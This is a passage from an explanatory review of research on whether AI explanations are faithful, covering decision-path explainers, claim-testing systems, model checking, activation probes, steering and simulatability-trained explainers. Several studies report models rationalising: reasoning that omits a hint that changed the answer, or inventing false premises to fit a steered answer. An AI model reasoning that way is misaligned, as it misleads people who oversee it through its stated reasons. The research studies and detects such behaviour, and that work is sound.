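These agents followed programmed strategies rather than ones learned from rewards. The explainer still treats them as black boxes, as it would a trained agent, and the researchers can compare its explanations with the known strategies.

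The method has three steps. The first fits the tree to the agent's behaviour with a procedure called DAgger. The tree controls the agent for a while, and the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached. The software then adds these examples to the existing set and refits the tree. This corrects the tree in situations that arise only after it has made a mistake.

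The second step is to follow the tree from top to bottom for one state and record each question and its answer. For the delivery robot, this *decision path* might be "Another robot in the corridor: yes. Action: charge." An explanation that kept to this path would not mention the battery.

In the third step, a language model receives a description of the environment and of what the path represents, some examples, the path and the action. It then writes the explanation.

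The tree copies the agent's actions but not necessarily its reasons. If the corridor were usually busy when the robot's battery was low, a tree that tested only the battery level could predict most of the robot's actions. Zhang and colleagues accept that the tree is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation can still be useful if it roughly captures the agent's behaviour, much as people's theories about their pets are useful.

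### Two strategies with the same action

Forecasting the step after the one being explained can expose a wrong explanation that fits the current step. In one example, the engineer moves east, as it would under either Search or Rescue, so a rationaliser could give either strategy as the reason. The next move depends on the strategy, because a searching engineer is heading for unexplored rooms and a rescuing engineer for rubble. A forecast of that move can therefore show which reason is wrong. The decision paths also differ, with the Search path mostly checking whether rooms have been explored and the Rescue path checking where the rubble is.

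The researchers had GPT-4 explain the agent's actions using the decision path, a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or neither. GPT-4 then used its explanation to predict the agent's next action and the intent behind it. A human expert graded the results. In "long-term" cases, the agent was more than one step from its immediate goal. In "short-term" cases, it would reach the goal on the next step. In "ambiguous" cases, both strategies gave the same current action but different next ones. Each cell gives the accuracy for the action, then for the intent.

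| Strategy and state | Decision path | Past behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 80% / 75% | 65% / 55% | 55% / 50% |
| Rescue, short-term | 40% / 75% | 75% / 75% | 65% / 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% / 85% | 80% / 70% | 80% / 75% |
| Search, long-term | 95% / 100% | 60% / 40% | 65% / 25% |
| Search, short-term | 80% / 95% | 45% / 45% | 50% / 35% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% / 95% | 5% / 5% | 30% / 10% |
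| Fixed | 40% / 25% | 65% / 0% | 35% / 0% |

In the ambiguous states, GPT-4 correctly predicted 80% of Rescue agents' actions even without the decision path or examples of past behaviour. For Search agents, it predicted only 30%, and adding examples of past behaviour lowered this to 5%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 predicts by default that an agent will go straight for rubble and victims, unless the decision path shows otherwise. Its good results on Rescue agents are therefore weak evidence that it understood them. A tester who had used only Rescue agents could easily have missed this default.

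### Right forecasts and wrong reasons

In the short-term Rescue states, the explainer with the decision path correctly predicted 15 of 20 intents (75%) but only 8 of 20 actions (40%). In at least 7 cases, then, GPT-4 identified the right intent but predicted the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path, which contains only the rules behind the current action. When that action completes the agent's goal, the path usually has too little information to predict the next action. They suggest adding the current observation to the prompt.

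The Fixed agents produced the opposite result. Given examples of their past behaviour, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of their actions but none of their intents, and only 5% of its explanations identified the strategy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had already pointed this out in *Understanding Your Agent*, an earlier version of the work. GPT-4 had identified that the agent moved north and south, and could rule out moving north from the top row, so it could continue the pattern without recognising that the agent was following a set route.

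The decision path gave much better explanations of the Fixed agents, identifying their strategy 80% of the time, but GPT-4 predicted only 40% of their actions from it. Scoring only the next action would have favoured the explanations that were nearly always wrong. Grading the intent as well avoids this mistake, but it requires knowing the agent's real intent, which the researchers knew because they had programmed the agents.

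### Forecasts by people

GPT-4's forecasts show what the explainer could infer, but not what a reader would learn from the explanation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 people. The participants watched an animation of an agent's movements, without being told its strategy, and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again.

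The explanations came from four sources: the decision-path method, the method based on past behaviour, a template that put the path into words, and a human expert. The *odds* of a correct forecast are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and an *odds ratio* is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

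| Decision-path explanation compared with | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.15 | 6–33 |
| Past-behaviour explanation | 18.14 | 5–61 |
| Template | 4.01 | 1.5–11 |

(The paper's main text lists these figures in an order that would attach them to different comparisons. Its statistical appendix names each comparison explicitly.)

An odds ratio of 14 means that the odds of being right were 14 times as high, which would raise accuracy from 30% to about 86%, for example. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study was small, but the direction is clear. Thinking about the question again can't explain the whole effect, because people who read the other explanations also predicted twice.

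The study found no significant difference between decision-path explanations and those written by the expert. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because only 16 pairs of forecasts had one right answer and one wrong. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10–6 split of those pairs, and even a 12–4 split wouldn't have been significant. The study could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of explanation.

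The same participants' preferences would have ranked the explanations differently, which shows the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. Participants preferred the expert's explanations to the decision-path ones, even though they predicted with similar accuracy using either. They had no significant preference between the decision-path explanations and those based on past behaviour, even though they predicted far better with the decision path. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of some other agent.

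In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues reported that 40 people preferred the decision-path explanations to those based on past behaviour. But the participants could see what the agent did next, so they were judging with hindsight.

The researchers found no general link between forecasting accuracy and false statements in the explanations, which they call *hallucinations*. The correlation was not significant for GPT-4, and the presence of a hallucination made no significant difference to people's forecasts in any comparison. People's forecasts were less accurate when they believed a statement was false, but only in the comparison between decision-path and expert explanations. The researchers could not show that people spotted real hallucinations, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial ability to do so.

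A false detail in an explanation may not affect the reader's forecast. If an explanation correctly states that the engineer is looking for rubble but puts a victim in the wrong room, the reader may still predict the engineer's next move. A correct forecast therefore doesn't show that every sentence of the explanation is true.

### Testing each claim on the agent

One response is to test each sentence of an explanation separately. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes FAX, a system that checks an explanation before the user sees it (XAI stands for explainable AI). The paper's agents play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and the researchers trained three of them with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker earned more for achievements related to diamonds, the Item Hoarder for a large inventory, and the Pacifist lost points for attacking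 monsters.

Like the explainers in Raval and colleagues' audit, FAX is given the action it has to explain, but it can also experiment on the agent. A language model gathers information with several tools, drafts an explanation and splits it into claims, such as "The agent chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron". For each doubtful claim, the model plans up to three tests whose results the claim predicts. In this case, it could remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

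The software runs the agent in the edited state, and the language model marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. The language model then rewrites the explanation. It removes or corrects refuted claims, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain. The engineers tested the low-battery explanation of the delivery robot in the same way.

Kim and colleagues scored the finished explanations in a similar way. They gave each explanation to a separate run of a language model, which wrote five predictions. Each prediction consisted of a claim, an edit to the state and the action the agent should then take. The score is the share of predictions that matched what the agent did.

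The benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios, each combining an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions are about why the agent did something, eleven about what would happen if the state changed, ten about when the agent would take a certain action, and ten about its plans.

| Source of the explanation | Share of predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Fixed workflow with tools, no verification | 0.17 |
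| Free use of tools | 0.18 |
| Fixed workflow, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

Reflection didn't improve the model's draft, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the rise. The researchers also rescored FAX and the reflection version on identical drafts, and FAX scored 0.22 higher and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Readers would have been unlikely to notice the difference from the text. A language model rated both the unverified workflow and FAX at 0.90 for informativeness and at least 0.97 for fluency.

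FAX's predictions were still wrong more often than right. Its score also varied with the evaluation, from 0.40 when the researchers repeated the scoring with the same evaluator to 0.28 when they used a smaller one, although FAX stayed ahead both times. The paper gives no score for an evaluator that predicts the same actions without an explanation, so it doesn't measure a simulatability gain.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

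The evaluator derives a separate set of tests for each explanation from the claims in it. Suppose the only claim in one explanation is that the delivery robot delivers when the corridor is clear. The evaluator writes five tests with a clear corridor, and all five predictions are correct. A longer explanation covers clear and occupied corridors but is wrong about what the robot does when the charger is broken, so it passes four tests out of five.

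The short explanation scores 100% and the long one 80%. But suppose the engineers test both in the same ten states: four with a clear corridor, four with an occupied one and two with a broken charger. The short explanation supports four correct forecasts and the long one eight. This is again the difference between precision and generality, since an explanation can score higher because it covers fewer states.

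Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading the scores alongside informativeness. FAX's high informativeness is some evidence that it didn't score higher just by making easier claims, but that figure is a language model's rating of how useful the text seems. Testing every explanation on the same set of edited states would be a better check. Mayne and colleagues did something similar, using the same pairs of records with and without each explanation.

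FAX may also have an advantage because it has already run experiments on the agent. If its explanation includes the fact that the agent turned left after losing its wood, the evaluator might propose the same edit and copy the answer. In their tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions copied this way, but they don't mention such a penalty for Crafter. They also didn't include a control explainer that could run as many experiments as FAX without aiming them at particular claims. Some of the rise from 0.20 to 0.46 could therefore come from extra information about the agent rather than from removing false claims.

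### Knowing the task and knowing the model

The tabular tests covered classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The evaluator predicted whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's estimated probability, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70.

A model that has never examined a diabetes classifier can do well on this test because it knows that high glucose is a sign of diabetes. Its explanations may correctly predict the classifier's outputs without being based on anything the classifier did. Prior knowledge could also account for Lu and colleagues' MountainCar results.

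To separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the model, the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, which was glucose for diabetes and the number of previous crimes for reoffending. FAX's score barely changed, at 0.71. The score of the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the tables, or 0.68 according to the text.

Most of that fall came from the reoffending data, and the model's score on the diabetes data rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Retraining can also change a classifier in other ways, so Kim and colleagues treat the experiment only as a diagnostic. But it does suggest that some test agents should behave in ways a well-informed outsider wouldn't expect, as the Search and Fixed agents did.

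### Checking claims with an exact model

Some claims in an explanation are about the environment and can be checked without running the agent. *Model checking* is a way of proving facts about a system by analysing every state it can reach. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used it to grade language models that might serve as explainers.

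The method needs a complete description of the environment, including the probability of each result of each action. The software then calculates $V(s)$, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$, the probability of reaching it by taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a robot on ice can go right, which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a hole. Or it can go up, which reaches a safe tile with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a hole. The goal is certain from the safe tile, so:

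$$Q(s,\text{right}) = 0.8, \qquad Q(s,\text{up}) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \qquad V(s) = 0.9$$

An explainer that calls going right the best choice is wrong, and nobody has to judge how convincing its explanation sounds.

Gross and Spieker asked three language models about seven environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a job-scheduling task. The questions covered the best and worst actions in a state, the probability of success, which of two states was safer, and whether a group of states contained a dead end. The researchers chose up to 20 cases for each type of question and favoured those they expected to be hardest.

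| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Even the best model, Qwen3.5, performed unevenly. It scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle, a classic that may well have been in its training data, but 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53.

These questions are about optimal behaviour, not about what a particular agent did or why. Gross and Spieker argue that answering them correctly is necessary for faithful explanations, because any explanation of a decision breaks down into claims about the environment. That seems too strong, since "The robot charges when the corridor is occupied" can be a faithful explanation even if the person giving it doesn't know whether charging is a good choice. Grading answers against optimal behaviour also risks breaking Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against grading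 explanations by the correct answer.

The same software could analyse a particular agent. If the tester holds the agent's policy fixed, the model checker can calculate the probability that the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. Gross and Spieker mention this extension but didn't test it.

Model checking would still leave part of an explanation unchecked. Suppose an explainer writes that the agent avoided the left-hand path because it leads to a dead end. A model checker can prove that there is a dead end on the left, but an agent that always turns right would have avoided it too. To find out whether the dead end influenced the agent's choice, the tester has to move it to the right and run the agent again.

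## Forecasting the answer from a model's internal activations

So far, a state has meant the situation an agent faces, such as a junction or a patient's record, but a language model also has an internal state. It reads a prompt as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The activations at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt before the model has written any reasoning. If a probe can predict the final answer from these activations, the chain of thought that follows may only justify a choice the model has already made.

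### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models from 2024: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima;
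- whether some behaviour is socially acceptable;
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible;
- whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of three objects.

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

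$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

This is a *difference-of-means probe*. It scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between the activations $x$ and the direction $w$. A higher score predicts "yes". The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

They measured success on 500 other questions using AUC, much as Karvonen and colleagues did. AUC is the chance that a random question the model answered "yes" scores higher than a random one it answered "no", so guessing would again give 0.5. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's figures.

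| Task | AUC (lowest to highest) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 (0.988–1.000) | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 (0.993–0.998) | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sport | 0.910 (0.808–0.961) | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 (0.688–0.878) | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe seems to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet its probe had an AUC of 0.988. A probe that had picked up only the correct answer couldn't have scored so high, unless many of the model's errors were replies with no readable answer.

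Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes did worst on logical deduction because the models work out those answers while reasoning. However, Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning on that task, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, and also had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A low AUC doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, because a weak model whose answers are close to guesses is hard to predict whether or not it decides early.

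The researchers also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. On 50 questions that a model had answered correctly, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time, so the models could usually reach the answer without writing any reasoning. But when the researchers supplied reasoning that implied the wrong answer, the models changed 52–78% of their answers about anachronisms.

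### Changing the early answer

Like any forecaster, a probe may rely on something that plays no part in producing the answer. To find out whether the direction $w$ influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

This is called *steering*. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, they also steered in random directions of the same length at right angles to $w$, because a large enough push in any direction can make a model answer at random, which would change about half of its yes/no answers.

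For every model and task, steering along $w$ changed more answers than the random pushes. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where the random pushes left most answers unchanged.

The written reasoning changed too. One steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and changed its answer to match. Another correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning behind the steered wrong answers, and a random sample of 200 of its verdicts divided like this:

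| Reasoning behind the wrong answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| False premises that support the answer | 47 |
| True premises that don't support the answer | 40 |
| False premises that don't support the answer | 108 |
| Judged sound | 5 |

The Messi case looks like rationalisation, with the model inventing a fact to suit an answer. But steering may have changed the premise first, and reasoning from that premise may then have produced the answer.

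Cox and colleagues point to the limes case as evidence against this, because the answer changed while the reasoning still supported the original one. But they steered the tokens of the final answer as well as the reasoning, so they may have pushed the model directly into writing "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. Judging by the largest group in the sample, steering also seems to have often just damaged the model's ability to reason.

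The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering along $w$ had a negligible effect even there. Cox and colleagues think such models work out most of their answers during the reasoning. The paper's main finding may therefore not apply to models trained this way.

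### Detecting the influence of a hint

An early answer is more suspicious when it comes from something the reasoning never mentions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) created this situation in *Catching rationalization in the act* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions from four standard tests. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

One hint claimed that an expert favoured a certain option, and another labelled the option as correct in a tag. In the third, the conversation already contained a reply, presented as the model's own, that chose the option, and the user asked the model to explain its reasoning. This third hint changed the most answers, and it is similar to asking an explainer about a known action.

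The researchers also ran each question without the hint, so they could sort the responses:

| Type of response | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same answer as before |

For the expert and tag hints, they excluded any response whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning and at the end of it. These probes could detect more complicated patterns than a difference of means. For comparison, they used GPT-5-nano as a monitor, which read the prompt, reasoning and answer and rated how likely the hint was to have changed the answer.

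Probes on activations from before the reasoning distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor did after reading everything. Probes on activations from after the reasoning outperformed the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. On one science question, Qwen switched from A to B because of a hint in a tag, then defended B without mentioning the hint. The monitor detected no influence, while the probe after the reasoning gave a score of 0.954 out of 1.

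The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was a small model given only written instructions. A stronger or specially trained monitor might do better.

Distinguishing motivated from aligned responses may also be easier than it sounds. The hint agrees with the model's own answer in the aligned cases and conflicts with it in the motivated ones, so a probe could separate them by detecting the conflict, without any information about whether the model would give in. Including the resistant responses makes a better test, because the hint conflicts with the model's answer there too. On that test, probes applied before the reasoning had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82, well above chance, but they would still make many errors.

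Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen on one of the tests, its accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance rate of 0.25 in the middle and 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Accuracy at the end was high even when the model rejected the hint, so the probe wasn't just detecting the model's choice.

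### Probes that read back the explanation

After the model has written its reasoning, its activations also carry information about that text. This is a weakness of placing a probe after the reasoning rather than before it.

Mendi and Bent (2026) show in *Why2Speak* how this can mislead. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B follows a synthetic group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Each conversation comes from a scenario that calls for one of five contributions: correcting an error, defining a concept, supplying data, identifying a source or drawing the discussion together. The researchers therefore know the right reason for speaking, and they use GPT-5 to classify the reason the model gives in its chain of thought.

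The model's stated reason matched the dataset's correct reason in 37.8% of cases for the original model, 42.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, and 47.4% when the reward also included a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning. These figures compare the model's text with the dataset, not with anything inside the model, so the increase doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. The increase is also uncertain, because two people who classified 120 of the explanations agreed on only 38.3% of them.

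The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activations in cases where the stated reason matched the right one, then applied them to the 82 to 89 cases per model where it didn't. The table shows which of the two reasons the probes' readings matched.

| Model | Position of the probe | Matched the right reason | Matched the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% |
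| Original | After reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | Before reasoning | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | After reasoning | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| Rewarded with the bonus | Before reasoning | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| Rewarded with the bonus | After reasoning | 19.5% | 39.0% |

Before the original model's reasoning, the probe matched the right reason slightly more often than the stated one, so its later match with the stated reason may come from the written explanation. A tester who had used the probe only after the reasoning might have concluded that the model's stated reasons were its real ones. Similarly, if the delivery robot's explainer has just written that the battery was low, a probe that finds "low battery" in the explainer's activations may be detecting only that sentence.

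Mendi and Bent say that the early match with the stated reason largely disappears in all three models. But in the model rewarded for accuracy, the stated reason matched the probe equally often at both points. Neither of that model's differences was statistically significant, so the table doesn't show whether it had its reason in advance.

Mendi and Bent's probes for the decision itself predicted "speak" or "stay silent" with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end. They conclude that the model decides late. But models also tend to write their conclusion at the end, so these probes, too, may be reading back what the model has written. Okcu and colleagues checked for this in their maze experiment by counting only the text before the first mention of a move, and the forecast still improved.

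### Knowing about the maze and acting on it

The maze experiment also shows that a model can have information about its surroundings without acting on it. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's situation from its activations, then tested them on new situations.

| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
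|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent held the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Although the situation became harder to read, the agent's moves came to fit it better. The researchers measured the fit with the *belief-action gap*. They treated the probes' output as the agent's belief about its situation, and took the value of each situation from the model they had fitted to its moves. If $v(a)$ is the value of where move $a$ leads, the gap for the chosen move is

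$$\text{gap} = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[v(a')] - \mathbb{E}[v(a)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the agent's estimated beliefs. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is beside the door and a 20% chance that it is one square away. Moving right is worth 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, while moving up is worth 1 in both. The expected values are 1.6 and 1, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

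The average gap fell from 0.467 before the reasoning to 0.268 after it. This is only indirect evidence that reasoning helped the agent use what it knew. The researchers fitted separate values before and after, so some of the fall could come from a better fit to the later moves.

The accuracies given earlier for forecasts from these values, 29.2% before the reasoning and 45.2% after it, are for different moves. The 29.2% is for moves the researchers forced the agent to make without reasoning, and the 45.2% is for moves it chose after reasoning. The forced moves were also spread much more unevenly over the four directions. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much reasoning improves a forecast.

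In three cases, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the wall in separate runs, showing the agent the same maze and varying amounts of its original reasoning, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. Being asked may have led the agent to use information that it hadn't used when it moved. In 15 other situations, its answers about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes on its original activations were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

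Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they do show a risk for explainers that rely on what an agent knows. The explanation "It turned left because the way ahead was blocked" could be false even if the agent had that information, since the same information sometimes made no difference.

### When an early answer points to rationalisation

There are several objections to concluding that the reasoning is a rationalisation just because a probe can predict the answer early, and each objection needs a different control.

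An agent's early preference may change as it reasons. Before the agent in the maze wrote any reasoning, it gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.34, and much of that came from a habit of favouring right. The average was 0.66 when it went on to move right and 0.14 when it moved up or down. The agent changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Even when it gave a move a probability above 0.9, it later changed its preference 8.9% of the time. A tester should therefore repeat the forecast throughout the reasoning and record when it stops changing.

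The probe may be detecting the content of the question rather than the model's decision. Anyone could guess from the words alone that a model will approve of "Keeping things clean", one of Cox and colleagues' examples. To check for this, researchers can train a simple classifier on the text of the prompt and see whether the probe predicts the answer more accurately. Cox and colleagues don't report this comparison, but Mendi and Bent do.

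| Version of Qwen3-8B | Text alone | Probe before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before deciding | 0.631 | 0.664 |
| Trained to decide immediately | 0.621 | 0.997 |

The figures are AUCs. The probe learned little from the version that reasons beyond what was already in the words of the prompt, but it clearly detected a decision in the version trained to decide immediately.

In Mendi and Bent's dataset, many of the moments that called for silence came from ordinary chat, while the moments that called for speaking came from the specially written scenarios, so a probe could also score well by recognising the kind of conversation. To prevent this, the researchers compared only similar conversations with each other. On complete conversations, rather than the short extracts used in the table, the probe did have a modest advantage over the text.

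A related worry is that a probe may detect how difficult the question is. This matters less for Cox and colleagues, whose probe had to distinguish "yes" from "no", because difficulty alone doesn't favour either answer. It matters more for Mirtaheri and Belkin, because a model probably follows hints more often when it is unsure, so a probe that detected only this uncertainty could predict many of the motivated responses. The tester could check for this by comparing questions on which the model was equally confident without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report such a check, and they say it is not yet known which features their probes rely on.

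Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may have no influence on its answer. Steering the activations can test this if the result is compared with that of a random push. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided their agent was from its activations near the end of the text it had written so far. But when they steered those activations towards a particular move, the agent switched to it 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random push. This doesn't prove that the agent wasn't using the information, because steering other layers or using other methods might have worked.

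Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers paired the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the agent gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in that maze. The reasoning can therefore change which move the agent favours, rather than only justifying a fixed choice.

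Finally, some questions are so easy that the model doesn't need to reason. The tester can find these by damaging the reasoning and measuring the effect on the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, deleted the steps after it, and measured how far the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival fell. If $m$ is that lead, the score is

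$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. On a set of logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 84.3. Gemma 2 9B averaged −52.5, so its lead grew when the reasoning was damaged, but it still answered 99.0% of the questions correctly. Its reasoning evidently wasn't what made its answers correct.

Damaging the reasoning can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the reasoning's content. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, their model changed 27.7% of its decisions. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, it changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point difference is a better estimate of how much the content of the first half mattered than either figure alone.

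Even if a model settles on its answer early and never uses its reasoning, the reasons it gives may be true. A model that recognises an iPhone at Iwo Jima as an anachronism before it writes anything, then explains that iPhones didn't exist in 1945, has probably named what determined its answer, so its explanation isn't a rationalisation even though it came after the decision. The tester can check this by replacing the iPhone with a field radio and asking again. If the model still finds an anachronism, something other than the iPhone led to its first answer.

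## Training explainers by whether others can predict the action

The tests described so far grade existing explanations, but a developer can also use the grade as a reward to train the explainer. The explainer writes an explanation, a reader tries to predict the agent's behaviour from it, and reinforcement learning makes the explainer more likely to write explanations that lead to correct predictions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes this kind of reward for language models that explain their own behaviour.

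Rewarding an explainer when a reader correctly predicts the action targets faithfulness more closely than rewarding it for text that people like. But the explainer will learn anything that makes the reader's predictions correct, so whether its explanations are faithful depends heavily on what the explainer and the reader can each see.

### Hiding the action from the explainer

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a language model to explain an agent's decisions without showing it those decisions. In SMAC, one of their tasks, a team of trained units fights in the strategy game StarCraft II. The explainer reads four consecutive steps of a unit's history, with the last action removed, and writes an analysis.

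Three small language models, called proxies, then stand in for human readers. Each proxy receives the situation and the explanation, followed by the words "Therefore, the missing action is", and the software records the probability that the proxy continues with each possible action. These scores are noisy because a proxy can misinterpret a good explanation.

Yang and colleagues therefore train a *flow model* on the proxies' scores. The model starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a score for each possible decision, using the situation and the explanation. The software runs it from several random starts and averages the results.

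The explainer earns a reward of 1 if the true decision comes out on top. It also earns a smaller reward for each sentence, equal to the change in the true decision's probability when the reader adds that sentence. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ sentences, the reward for sentence $k$ is

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

With invented numbers for the robot, which charged:

| Text read so far | Probability of "charge" | Reward for the sentence |
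|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 0.30 | |
| "Another robot is in the corridor." | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| "The robot still has a parcel to deliver." | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| "It tends to turn back when it meets another robot." | 0.80 | +0.45 |

The sentence rewards add up to 0.50, the final probability minus the starting one. This part of the reward is therefore a simulatability gain, measured in probability instead of accuracy.

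### What the training achieved

Yang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions from two datasets. They took professional exam questions in medicine, law, accounting and psychology from MMLU, and word problems from MathQA. GPT-4o read each finished explanation and inferred the decision.

| Training method | SMAC | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-model rewards | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
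| Proxies' scores used directly | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| KTO (learns from preferred and rejected explanations) | 72.1% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| ReFT (reinforcement learning on written reasoning) | 72.2% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Imitating example explanations only | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |

Accuracy was 6.9 to 12.4 percentage points lower without the flow model. The full method beat the other trained explainers by 1.9 points (KTO on MMLU) to 18.2 points (imitation on SMAC).

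In a separate test, 45 people each read explanations of three MathQA problems. They inferred the right answer 89.2% of the time from the flow-trained explanations, 63.5% from ReFT's and 59.1% from those of DPO, another preference-based method. About 60% rated the flow-trained explanation the most logical and the easiest to follow, and 46% found it the most useful for choosing an answer.

Of these three tests, only SMAC involves an agent with a policy of its own. A fourth task, AI2-THOR, also uses a trained policy, for simulated household robots, but the researchers reported task success rates, not how often a reader inferred the action. In MMLU and MathQA, the "decision" is the correct answer to the question, so the explainer learns to solve problems and lead a reader to the solution. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against grading by the correct answer applies here. GPT-4o can also answer many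 such questions without an explanation. The paper doesn't report how accurately it does this, so the simulatability gain is unknown. The human test used only the maths problems.

### What the flow model contributes

In one legal question that illustrates the flow model's purpose, a woman slips on an egg roll in a restaurant, and the right answer depends on how long the egg roll had been on the floor. According to the explanation, it had been there for a substantial time. A proxy still gave the wrong option a probability of 0.93, while the flow model gave that same probability to the right option.

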